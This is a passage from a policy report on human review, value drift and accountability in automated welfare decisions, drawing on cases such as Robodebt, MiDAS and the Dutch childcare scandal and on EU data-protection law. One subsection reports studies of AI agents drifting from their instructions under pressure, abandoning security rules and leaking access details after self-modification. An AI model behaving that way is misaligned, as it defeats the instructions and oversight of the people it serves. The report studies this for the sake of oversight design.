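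Idaho's software was simpler still. Eppink (2023), the claimants' lawyer, told the US Senate that the formula for care budgets was in the hidden cells of a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet formula is easy to trace, so in theory Idaho could have fully explained every claimant's budget, but it called the formula a trade secret. Its notices made it very difficult for people to work out why their budgets had fallen, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016). The lawsuit also revealed that the state had built the formula from only 733 of 3,512 records, because it considered the rest incomplete or unreliable.

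### Does an official make a decision easier to explain?

Idaho had people at several stages. An assessor scored each person's needs and entered the data, and a reviewer heard the appeal. But according to Eppink, the reviewers didn't understand the formula either, so they couldn't explain its results, and they felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question them.

An official can explain a decision better when she has her own reasons for it. If she calls a tenant's employer and decides to ignore the tenant's back pay, she can write this down and somebody else can check it. If she follows a score, she has only the score to pass on. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "quasi-automation" and recommends that systems give their operators a clear rationale. A rationale would help officials write better letters,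 but it may not make them more critical of a system's recommendations, since explanations made no difference to how much Dutch police officers trusted recommendations.

An agency can check whether the reasons its officials write reflect how they decided by saving the machine's proposal, the official's notes and the time of each entry. If an official approved a refusal 20 seconds after opening the file and wrote the reasons afterwards, the reasons probably had little to do with the decision. The agency could also give welfare advisers 100 letters about refusals that it knows to be wrong, and count how many of the mistakes they can find from the letters alone.

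Improving letters could correct more errors than improving approval. If clearer letters raised the share of underpaid tenants who appeal from one in five to two in five, and every appeal still succeeded, the fully autonomous version of the example agency would correct 80 errors a month instead of 40. The agency could easily test whether clearer letters have this effect by sending each tenant one of two versions at random.

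The person who explains a decision doesn't have to be the person who approved it. An adviser who can see the rule trace can answer a tenant's questions about a fully automated refusal better than an official who approved a score without understanding it. Some people will need help to use even a good explanation. The Idaho court ordered the state to make sure each participant had a suitable representative before challenging a budget cut.

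## How decisions move away from their intended values over time

Value drift can happen because the model isn't updated when the population changes, because the code isn't updated when the law changes, because officials start using the tool differently, or because the model itself changes. A check that detects one of these causes can easily miss the others. A refusal letter may not reveal the drift either, since it can give the real reasons for a decision without showing that the agency would have granted the same claim five years earlier.

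### When the population changes

A statistical model can become unreliable when the people it assesses differ from those in its training data. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues call this distribution shift in *Bridging the gap* (2024), a review of machine learning in public agencies. Either the mix of people or the link between their characteristics and the outcome can change. One of their examples is an employment office that uses a model to decide which job seekers get support. If the model was trained on data from an older labour market, its predictions will probably get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed.

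Suppose the example agency's machine decides 7,000 claims a month on its own. It wrongly decides 0.5% of claims from tenants with steady wages and 5.5% of claims from tenants with irregular wages. If one claim in ten comes from a tenant with irregular wages, the overall error rate is 1%. If casual work spreads and the share rises to three in ten, the overall error rate doubles to 2%. The machine decides each group's claims as accurately as before, but it now makes about 116 wrong decisions a month about tenants with irregular wages, up from 39. The agency may have accepted this weakness when it affected few people, but it has never decided whether to accept it at this scale.

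A fixed-rule program can drift without making any errors. Suppose wages and prices both rise by 3% a year, but the income limit for a two-person household stays at €2,000 a month. A tenant who earns €1,850 today will earn about €2,145 in five years and lose her benefit, although she can't buy any more than before. This is drift only if the legislature meant the limit to keep its purchasing power, and an audit that compares decisions with the written rule won't detect it.

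Introducing a model can also invalidate the data it was trained on. Suppose an employment office has always given single parents extra help, which reduces the share who become long-term unemployed from 50% to 30%. A model trained on the office's records will rate their risk at 30%, lower than the 40% risk of another group that never got help. If the office then moves its help to the second group, the single parents' risk returns to 50%. The office wanted to help the people at greatest risk, but it has stopped helping them because its earlier help lowered their recorded risk. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest estimating what would happen to each person with and without support, but this requires good records of who got help and why.

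They also warn of label bias, which arises when a model predicts a convenient substitute for what the agency cares about. For example, admission to intensive care is an imperfect measure of how ill a Covid-19 patient is, because it also depends on whether a bed is free. Label bias that is present from the first day isn't drift, but the substitute can also change its meaning over time. If hospitals fill up and stop admitting some seriously ill patients to intensive care, a model trained on the new records will learn to rate such patients as less ill.

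### When the law changes but the code doesn't

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes an Australian system that kept applying an old law. Job seekers have to complete tasks such as attending appointments to keep their income support. Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel payments to anyone who repeatedly failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law. An official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, since somebody who missed a morning appointment might have turned up the same afternoon.

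The computer system continued to cancel a job seeker's payment automatically when an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for the failure that triggered the final penalty. Nobody considered whether the payment should be cancelled. This happened to 964 people before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, and another 45 people lost their payments afterwards under a related section of the law. All of these decisions were unlawful, although some of the people might still have lost their payments if an official had considered their circumstances.

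The department's policy staff and lawyers had each assumed that the other group understood how the change would affect the automated process. Services Australia, which runs the payments, asked about the new wording and said a meeting was "critically important", but then accepted that its processes could stay the same. The agencies also missed the problem in their quality checks, because both believed that automatic cancellation was consistent with the law. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

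In each of these cases, an official only judged the excuse and had no later chance to decide against cancelling, so a log of overrides would not have revealed the problem.

Code can also diverge from a law that hasn't changed. Deloitte reviewed the Australian system and found in June 2025 that its logic didn't match the policy or the intent of the legislation. Some of the harm to job seekers came from unexpected consequences of successive changes to the system. An agency could reduce both risks by recording which section of the law each part of the code implements, and checking that the two still match whenever either changes.

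### When officials change how they use the tool

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson's study of more than one million criminal cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. The changes then weakened as judges returned to their previous habits.

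The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for defendants with low or moderate risk rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, and so overruled the default recommendation almost two thirds of the time.

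This was value drift relative to what the recommendations were supposed to achieve. But the judges may have become more cautious for a better reason than habit, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, and judges may have noticed. The records show that judges departed from the tool's recommendations, but not whether the decisions or the recommendations struck the right balance between liberty and safety.

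Officials can also come to depend on a tool. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his research, in which systems that gave direct answers, rather than helping people think a problem through, were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the example agency can't use it to estimate how quickly its officials might stop noticing mistakes. But the agency has reason to repeat its test with planted errors every few months, since officials who did well in their first month may do much worse after two years.

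Reliance on a risk score can rise even if no official changes how they use it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline where less experienced call workers relied more on the score than senior ones did. As recruits replace retiring senior staff, the office as a whole may follow the score more often. The agency would then need to teach recruits to assess cases without the score, because reminding existing staff to be careful would not address the cause.

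### When the model itself changes

Retraining a model on recent cases is a common remedy for distribution shift, but it can create a feedback loop if the model's earlier outputs determined which cases the agency recorded. Suppose 5% of claims are false in both the north and the south of the example agency's area. For historical reasons, officials check 600 claims in the north and 400 in the south, and find 30 and 20 false ones. A model trained on these totals will send 60% of next year's checks to the north, and 60% of the false claims found will again come from there. The results seem to confirm the model, although false claims are equally common in both areas. If the agency instead sends nearly all its checks to the area with the higher total, the imbalance grows. The agency can avoid this by comparing the share of checks that find a false claim, which is 5% in both areas.

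In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled (decision 2018-765 DC) that an agency can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The Council reasoned that the agency has to understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to people, in detail and in terms they can follow, how the algorithm handled their cases. An agency can presumably still retrain a model if it tests and approves the new version before using it. The ruling therefore mostly affects systems that keep learning while they decide cases.

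Language-model agents can change their behaviour without retraining, because they act on the instructions, messages and notes in their input. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this, in which agents managed a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then received news and emails that favoured the other goal. All four models drifted to some extent, though the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). More emphatic instructions significantly reduced drift in all four.

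Newer models do better on the same task, but they can pick up drift from an older one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all the models tested held their goal for 30 rounds under similar pressure. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. If an agency upgrades its software, the better model could likewise pick up drift from its predecessor's case notes.

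Menon and colleagues also tested agents that managed a simulated emergency-room queue. The agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical urgency. Most recovered better than in the trading simulation. But an agent that gave in to the pressure would have treated the sickest patients first, which many people would prefer. A high drift score shows that an agent has departed from its instructions, but somebody still has to judge whether those instructions were good.

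The values a model learned in training may influence the direction of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and placed comments in the code arguing against it. In one setting, the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth of 12 requests it broke the rule in all ten runs. Two of the three models were generally more likely to abandon rules that conflicted with security or privacy than rules that protected them. The third, Grok Code Fast 1, sometimes drifted away from privacy. An agency that tests only the first few claims an agent processes could miss changes like these.

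Some agents also save lessons from earlier tasks and use them to rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with otherwise identical agents that couldn't change themselves. The self-changing agents nearly always completed more tasks, but they also had safety failures that the fixed agents avoided, such as revealing access details that a later task didn't require. The researchers searched for task sequences that led to failures, so the results show that harmless feedback can cause such failures but not how often it does.

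An agent may become less safe just by accumulating memories. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models sometimes behaved unsafely when they had a memory of past tasks, but never without it. In another, an agent's safety was stable until it collapsed suddenly at round 60, so a long run of good results may be poor evidence that an agent will stay safe.

Other simulations showed little drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave language models the values of survey respondents and had them hold repeated conversations. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 6.4% of these simulated people changed their value positions, even by the stricter of two measures. Yet the overall distribution of values in the simulated society was distorted. An agency that only compares an agent's decisions with last year's could therefore miss that the agent has been wrong from the start.

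None of these experiments involved real government decisions, and most put the agents under deliberate pressure, so they are better evidence of how drift can happen than of how much drift a benefits agency should expect. A cautious agency could start its agent afresh on every claim, with approved instructions and no memory of earlier claims. It would lose some of the improvement that Das and colleagues observed, but it would always know which instructions had produced a decision.

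### How soon an agency would notice

No study seems to have compared drift in the same decisions under all three oversight structures, but we can compare the information that an agency gets under each one.

Suppose the error rate among the example agency's 7,000 automated decisions suddenly rises from 1% to 2%, which means 70 extra wrong decisions a month. The agency audits randomly chosen decisions to find out whether this has happened. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of audits it needs is approximately:

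*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The two constants correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 2%, the agency needs about 790 audits, in which it would expect 16 errors instead of eight. At 100 audits a month, this takes eight months, during which the agency issues about 560 extra wrong decisions.

If officials review all 7,000 claims instead, the agency can track how many proposals they override. If they catch half of the wrong proposals and change 2% of the correct ones, overrides would rise from about 174 to 207 a month. This gives the agency roughly the same 80% chance of detecting the problem after one month. The table assumes an audit or a review takes 20 minutes.

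| Method | Hours a month | Time to an 80% chance of detection | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official review of all 7,000 claims | 2,333 | One month | About 34 |
| 100 random audits a month | 33 | Eight months | About 560 |
| 790 random audits in one month | 263 | One month | About 70 |

Full review gives a fast signal mainly because officials look at so many claims. A single month of intensive auditing gives a signal just as fast, takes about a ninth of the reviewing time, and avoids the errors these officials introduce when they review easy claims.

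Overrides are also a poor signal if the officials are drifting too. Suppose the machine's error rate doubles while officials, because they rely on it more, catch only 25% of its errors instead of 50%. They would still correct 35 errors a month, and the agency would see about 172 overrides in its log, almost the same as before. But missed errors would have risen from 35 to 105 a month.

In a hybrid structure, officials see only the 3,000 claims routed to them, so their overrides might reveal a fault that affects both groups but won't reveal one confined to the other 7,000. For example, if the law changes and officials know about it, they will correct proposals that follow the old rule, and the agency can then search the automated decisions for the same mistake.

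A fully autonomous structure has no overrides, so the agency depends on audits and appeals to detect errors. Appeals are a weak signal of a small rise in errors. If half of the 70 extra errors hurt tenants and one in five of those tenants appeals, the agency gets seven more appeals a month. It normally gets about 300, which could easily vary by 15 or 20 by chance.

Slow drift is much harder to detect under any structure. An agency would need about 16,300 audits to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%, which would take more than 13 years at 100 audits a month. If it compares each year only with the year before, it may never notice a long series of small increases. It should therefore compare its results with its original standard, and change that standard only by an explicit decision.

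A simple count reveals some changes immediately, without an audit. When the share of tenants with irregular wages rises from 10% to 30%, the number of such claims among the 7,000 rises from 700 to 2,100 a month.

The saved claims that an agency uses to test each new version of its software can also help it check its officials. The agency can remove the names and mix the claims into officials' ordinary work. If the answers change over the years, the way officials decide has probably changed. Somebody who knows the new rules has to work out the correct answers again after every amendment to the law. In Australia, a single test case about a job seeker who turned up a few hours late might have exposed the fault in 2022.

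## Who answers for a wrong decision

It is hard to say who was to blame when 964 Australian job seekers unlawfully lost their payments, because everyone involved had relied on somebody else. The same problem arises in offices without computers, but an agency's choice of oversight structure affects who can explain a wrong decision and who had a real chance to prevent it.

### What accountability requires

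The definition of accountability in the first section closely follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He calls whoever has to explain a decision the actor, which can be one official or a whole agency. The forum that questions and judges the actor can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or the official's own boss.

By this definition, publishing source code doesn't by itself make an agency accountable for the code, because nobody in particular has to read it and ask questions. Consulting tenants' groups before a launch isn't accountability either, because accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

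Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but can still get results through a more powerful parliament or minister. After Australia's health department merely "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation on aged-care overrides, a Senate committee renewed the pressure.

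The example agency's tenant was wrongly refused after back pay pushed her August wages over the limit. The table shows who might have to answer for the refusal.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Hybrid | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the refusal | The official, if she had reasons of her own | The official, or the managers if the machine decided | The managers in charge of the system |
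| Who could have prevented it | The official, if she had time to phone the employer; whoever chose to use one month's wages | The same people, and whoever set the routing rule | Whoever chose to use one month's wages |

Under all three structures, the tenant can hold the agency to account by appealing, without knowing which person made the mistake. Identifying that person matters when a forum wants to punish somebody or stop the error from happening again.

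### Responsible on paper

An agency can name an official as responsible for a decision without giving her the means to get it right. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) states the usual condition for responsibility, that a person knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. To meet it, an official needs time to learn the facts and authority to act on them.

Suppose the example agency employs four officials to approve 10,000 proposals a month. Each handles 2,500, including 100 wrong ones, and would approve 50 errors a month even if she caught half. With 28 officials and the same catch rate, each would approve about seven. Each of the four has signed approvals for far more mistakes, but a manager decided how many officials to employ.

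*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a similar problem in recruitment. A personnel officer uses software to rate job applicants, including for posts the software doesn't suit. She has had little training, her managers encourage her to use it, and she has no time to assess everyone herself. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, the officer can honestly say that the software seemed the fairest method available. That answer is inadequate, but punishing her wouldn't produce a better one. Her managers and the developer could say more, but the applicant may have no right to question them.

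Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the human nearest to a system can take the blame for it despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that night. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission also blamed it in part, although it described systemic problems too.

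Elish argues that focusing on the operators' errors drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The same could happen when an official approves a wrongful refusal, because her name is in the file but there may be no record of the meeting that set her quota.

### Many hands and machines that learn

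The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding the person responsible for a decision in a large organisation. Many committees and officials handle a policy, and people often leave before anyone notices that their ideas worked badly. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

A forum can deal with this by holding the whole organisation to account. This suits compensation, since the tenant gets her money without anyone tracing the error. The forum can also make the minister or agency head answer for everyone, as parliaments often do, although that person may have known nothing about the error. Holding every member of staff responsible would be simple but usually unfair. Punishing people according to their own contribution is fairest, but each contribution takes the most work to establish.

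Software involves more people in a decision, and some of them are hard for oversight bodies to hold to account. The IT experts who take over discretion from caseworkers often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the public finds these experts' work harder to scrutinise. They call the result a public accountability gap and distinguish it from a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone has a legitimate excuse. The first can exist without the second, as when a careless contractor never has to appear before a parliamentary committee.

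Ordinarily, somebody who operates a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

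Matthias says that having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it is not a general solution, at least for a cancer-diagnosis system meant for places without experts. Agencies that automate because they are short of staff face a milder version of this problem.

Matthias's argument doesn't cover most of the failures described so far. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and anyone could have predicted that this would misstate the fortnightly income of a person who had worked for half the year. Matthias also notes that people can inspect and correct systems that store their knowledge as explicit rules. Saying that nobody could have known is therefore usually a poor excuse for the errors of a fixed-rule program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn.

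### Whoever approved the system

Some responsibility may be easier to locate when no official acts on the case. If an official approves every refusal, the managers can say that she made the final decision, and she can say that she followed the system they gave her. If no official is involved, the managers no longer have that excuse. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that any decision is fully automated in the relevant sense, because someone always controls the automation and is responsible for it.

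This also answers part of Matthias's worry about learning machines. The example agency's director can't predict which claims the machine will get wrong, but she can know it will get about 400 wrong a month. If she approves the machine anyway, she can reasonably be required to justify that number and the arrangements for finding and compensating the people affected. Even if nobody deserves blame for a particular error, the agency can still compensate the person it affected.

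Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that final review comes too late because people have already made the important choices about what the system should optimise. He imagines a city whose software manages traffic, electricity, policing and budgets. Investment gradually shifts to neighbourhoods that already do well, and no official can fully explain why, although the software is working as designed. A reviewer might catch a miscalculation but can't decide how much efficiency the city should give up for equality. Santoro wants politicians and agencies to set limits on such trade-offs beforehand and require suppliers to prove that their systems meet those limits before winning a contract. Because the city is invented, he offers an argument about where to look for responsibility but no evidence of how often review fails.

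Responsibility is clearer only if somebody approved the system and knew what they were approving. A committee may have approved a version that the supplier has since replaced, and its members may have left. According to the claimants' lawyer, Arkansas began using its home-care algorithm before anyone on the state's staff could explain it.

The example agency could avoid some of this with a short approval record. The director would sign for a specific version of the system, the expected 400 errors a month, and the estimate that half of them leave tenants with too little. The record would include the error rate at which she must stop the system. A new director or a major update would require a new signature. If audits later found 800 errors a month and no one acted, a parliamentary committee would know whom to call and what to ask. The signature would achieve little if she had no power to stop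 the system, or if the finance ministry had already cut the staff who would have to take over.

### Who feels responsible, and whom the public trusts

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a machine's restrictions affect an overseer's sense of responsibility. They analysed answers from 274 people who watched ten short videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out up to five of them as unsafe, so participants could select six, four, two or one, depending on their group. The correct action was available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility and that of the AI and its developer.

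People with only one possible action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Ratings didn't differ significantly among the other three groups, so having two options was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups. According to the paper's summary, so were ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

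Participants also made better decisions with one available action than with two, four or six, and those last three groups did not differ significantly. Oversight therefore went best when the person contributed almost nothing, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such a case. But their AI never removed the right answer in the first nine rounds. An overseer with only one available action could not correct an AI's mistake.

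In the last round, no choice could have saved the drone, yet people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. This suggests that having a choice can make people feel responsible for harm they couldn't have prevented, which would make them more willing to accept the blame in a moral crumple zone. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and its participants weren't trained overseers and faced no real consequences. Officials who have met the families they are refusing might feel differently.

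Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked people in Germany to judge different ways of deciding the EU budget. Respondents considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide, the most democratic, but they rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians and AI decided together. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

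People may judge a decision about one family's rent differently from a budget, which affects everybody. If the result carries over to such individual decisions, an agency could gain public acceptance just by adding an official, whether or not she has time to read the files. Public acceptance is therefore a poor test of accountability.

### Can responsibility be impossible to assign?

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that for some combinations of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. In an acceptable division, the shares of responsibility for an outcome must add up to 100%, and at least one must be more than trivial. Only those who helped cause the outcome can have a share, and nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee it.

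These requirements can conflict when people and machines form a loop, in which each reacts to the others before the decision is final. For each machine, the theorem multiplies two measures of autonomy, each between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest of these products in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever:

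*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

For an official and two AI agents, the threshold for *a* is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three can take at most 30% of the responsibility, or 90% in total, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody. More auditing doesn't help unless it also makes the machines less autonomous.

The theorem doesn't apply to systems without such loops, however autonomous they are. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's government example, AI systems draft policies and summarise public comments for 20 elected officials and staff, who review everything before acting. The software doesn't react to them during the same decision, so influence runs in one direction. Each participant's contribution can therefore be traced, and there is no loop whose members can't predict one another's reactions.

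The exemption covers most of the systems in this report. When the example agency's machine proposes a refusal and an official approves it, there is no loop, as there would be if an agent rewrote its proposal each time she objected until she gave in.

Even for loops, the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The proof assumes an outcome that only the loop's members can affect, so everybody outside the loop gets a share of zero. The justification is that outsiders can't change how the members respond to one another. But someone who feeds a wrong figure into the loop can change the outcome without changing those responses, and a director who switched the system on surely contributed too. The theorem therefore gives no share to the person who, on the earlier argument, should answer for the system.

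Capping people's responsibility at their level of foresight also gives odd results for rare harms. A director who knows that 4% of decisions will be wrong could bear at most 4% of the responsibility for any one wrong decision. By that standard, most of the responsibility for ordinary accidents without AI could go unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this below their threshold by assuming that all contributors' foresight adds up to at least 100%. Courts don't generally divide responsibility this way, and can hold several people each liable for the whole harm.

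Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which all behaved as predicted. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent. The useful part for an agency is probably the advice to avoid tight loops between officials and agents, which make it harder to work out afterwards who influenced whom.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

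In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the cases that a risk model selected, and thousands of families still ended up with ruinous debts. The childcare benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority pays it in advance. For years, if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the cost, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A few hundred euros of missing receipts could lead to a debt of more than €10,000. The authority also denied a normal repayment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

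From 2013, a model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the indicators it came to use was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with the highest scores went to an official. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official didn't learn why a score was high, so she could check the paperwork but couldn't tell whether nationality had contributed to the score.

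People could also lose their payments without being selected by the model, because fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and then stopped payments to many of their customers at once. The all-or-nothing rule, rather than the model, set the size of the debts. A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but the penalty would have been just as harsh.

Several institutions could have intervened much earlier. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. Parents went to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out, so they couldn't see what they were supposed to have done wrong.

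The junior minister in charge resigned in December 2019. Ministers and senior officials finally explained themselves in November 2020, in public hearings before a parliamentary committee. The committee's report the following month described an "unprecedented injustice" and also criticised parliament and the courts. The whole government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister led the next government.

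No court punished the tax authority. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. Bovens had noted in 2007 that Dutch law accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for organs of the state. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 each, but many waited years longer for a decision on losses above that sum.

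### After Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The settlement would come to about A$260 each if spread evenly over the 433,000 people the scheme had pursued. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

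The Royal Commission of 2022 and 2023 made ministers and senior officials explain their decisions under oath. In 2024 the public service commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in all. Those who had already left the public service could no longer be fined or demoted.

Carr reports that when claimants in Michigan challenged MiDAS's accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. The state reimbursed people for lost benefits, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs, about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The plaintiffs had waited nearly nine years. By then, some of the people MiDAS had accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and some were still failing credit checks.

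The governor began replacing the agency's leadership in 2021, six years after the computer stopped making fraud findings. Steve Gray, the director who resigned in 2020, wasn't responsible for introducing MiDAS. Before becoming director, he had run a legal clinic that represented claimants against the agency.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explained | Ministers and officials, to a parliamentary committee | Ministers and officials, to a Royal Commission | The state, in court, but without evidence for the accusations |
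| Who paid | The state | The state | The state |
| Who faced consequences | A junior minister, then the whole government | 12 officials, though former staff escaped penalties | Agency leaders, years after the events |
| How long redress took | About seven years for the earliest families, longer for full damages | Up to five years for refunds, ten for the latest compensation | Nearly nine years for the settlement |

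Three notorious failures can't show which structure produces better accountability, and the countries' courts and parliaments also differ. But official review of individual cases doesn't guarantee quick redress, since the Dutch families waited about as long as the people affected by the other two failures.

The three cases also fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than Three Mile Island does. Frontline staff didn't take most of the public blame in any of them. For years the claimants did, because the agencies treated them as cheats or debtors and expected them to prove otherwise. An agency can change this without settling who was at fault, by suspending collection as soon as someone disputes a debt and requiring its own staff to produce the evidence.

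## What the law allows each structure to decide

Courts and inquiries dealt with Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare debts years after the damage was done. Some laws try to prevent such damage by limiting which decisions software can make alone. The limits usually depend on whether a person takes part in the decision, how much harm the decision could do, or whether the rules leave room for judgment, so a system that is lawful under one test can be unlawful under another.

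### Whether a person took part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision on housing benefit clearly has such effects. The article's wording covers grants as well as refusals. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

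The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by an EU or national law that protects the person's rights. A benefits agency will nearly always need an authorising law, because it has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent. Under Article 22, public agencies therefore mostly need a legislature to approve the automation first.

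The meaning of "solely" is less clear when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a German credit agency had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

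If the example agency bought fraud scores from a company and its officials refused almost everybody with a high score, the score would probably count as the decision, even with an official's name on every refusal. The ruling sets no threshold for how heavily someone must rely on a score for it to count. It is less clear whether the ruling covers scores that an agency calculates itself, because the agency could explain both the score and the decision. Whether a score counts as the decision matters to tenants because the right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies only to automated decisions of this kind.

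The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. It kept the test but generally lets software make significant decisions alone, which the earlier rule generally prohibited. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Data protection law could therefore allow a British agency to let software refuse an ordinary housing claim, but the agency would need a more specific legal basis if the award depended on the tenant's disability.

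Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states also wanted to keep the prohibition, and an April 2026 compromise text restored it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

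The main change remaining in the June version, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders and insurers but make little difference to a benefits agency, which doesn't rely on contracts.

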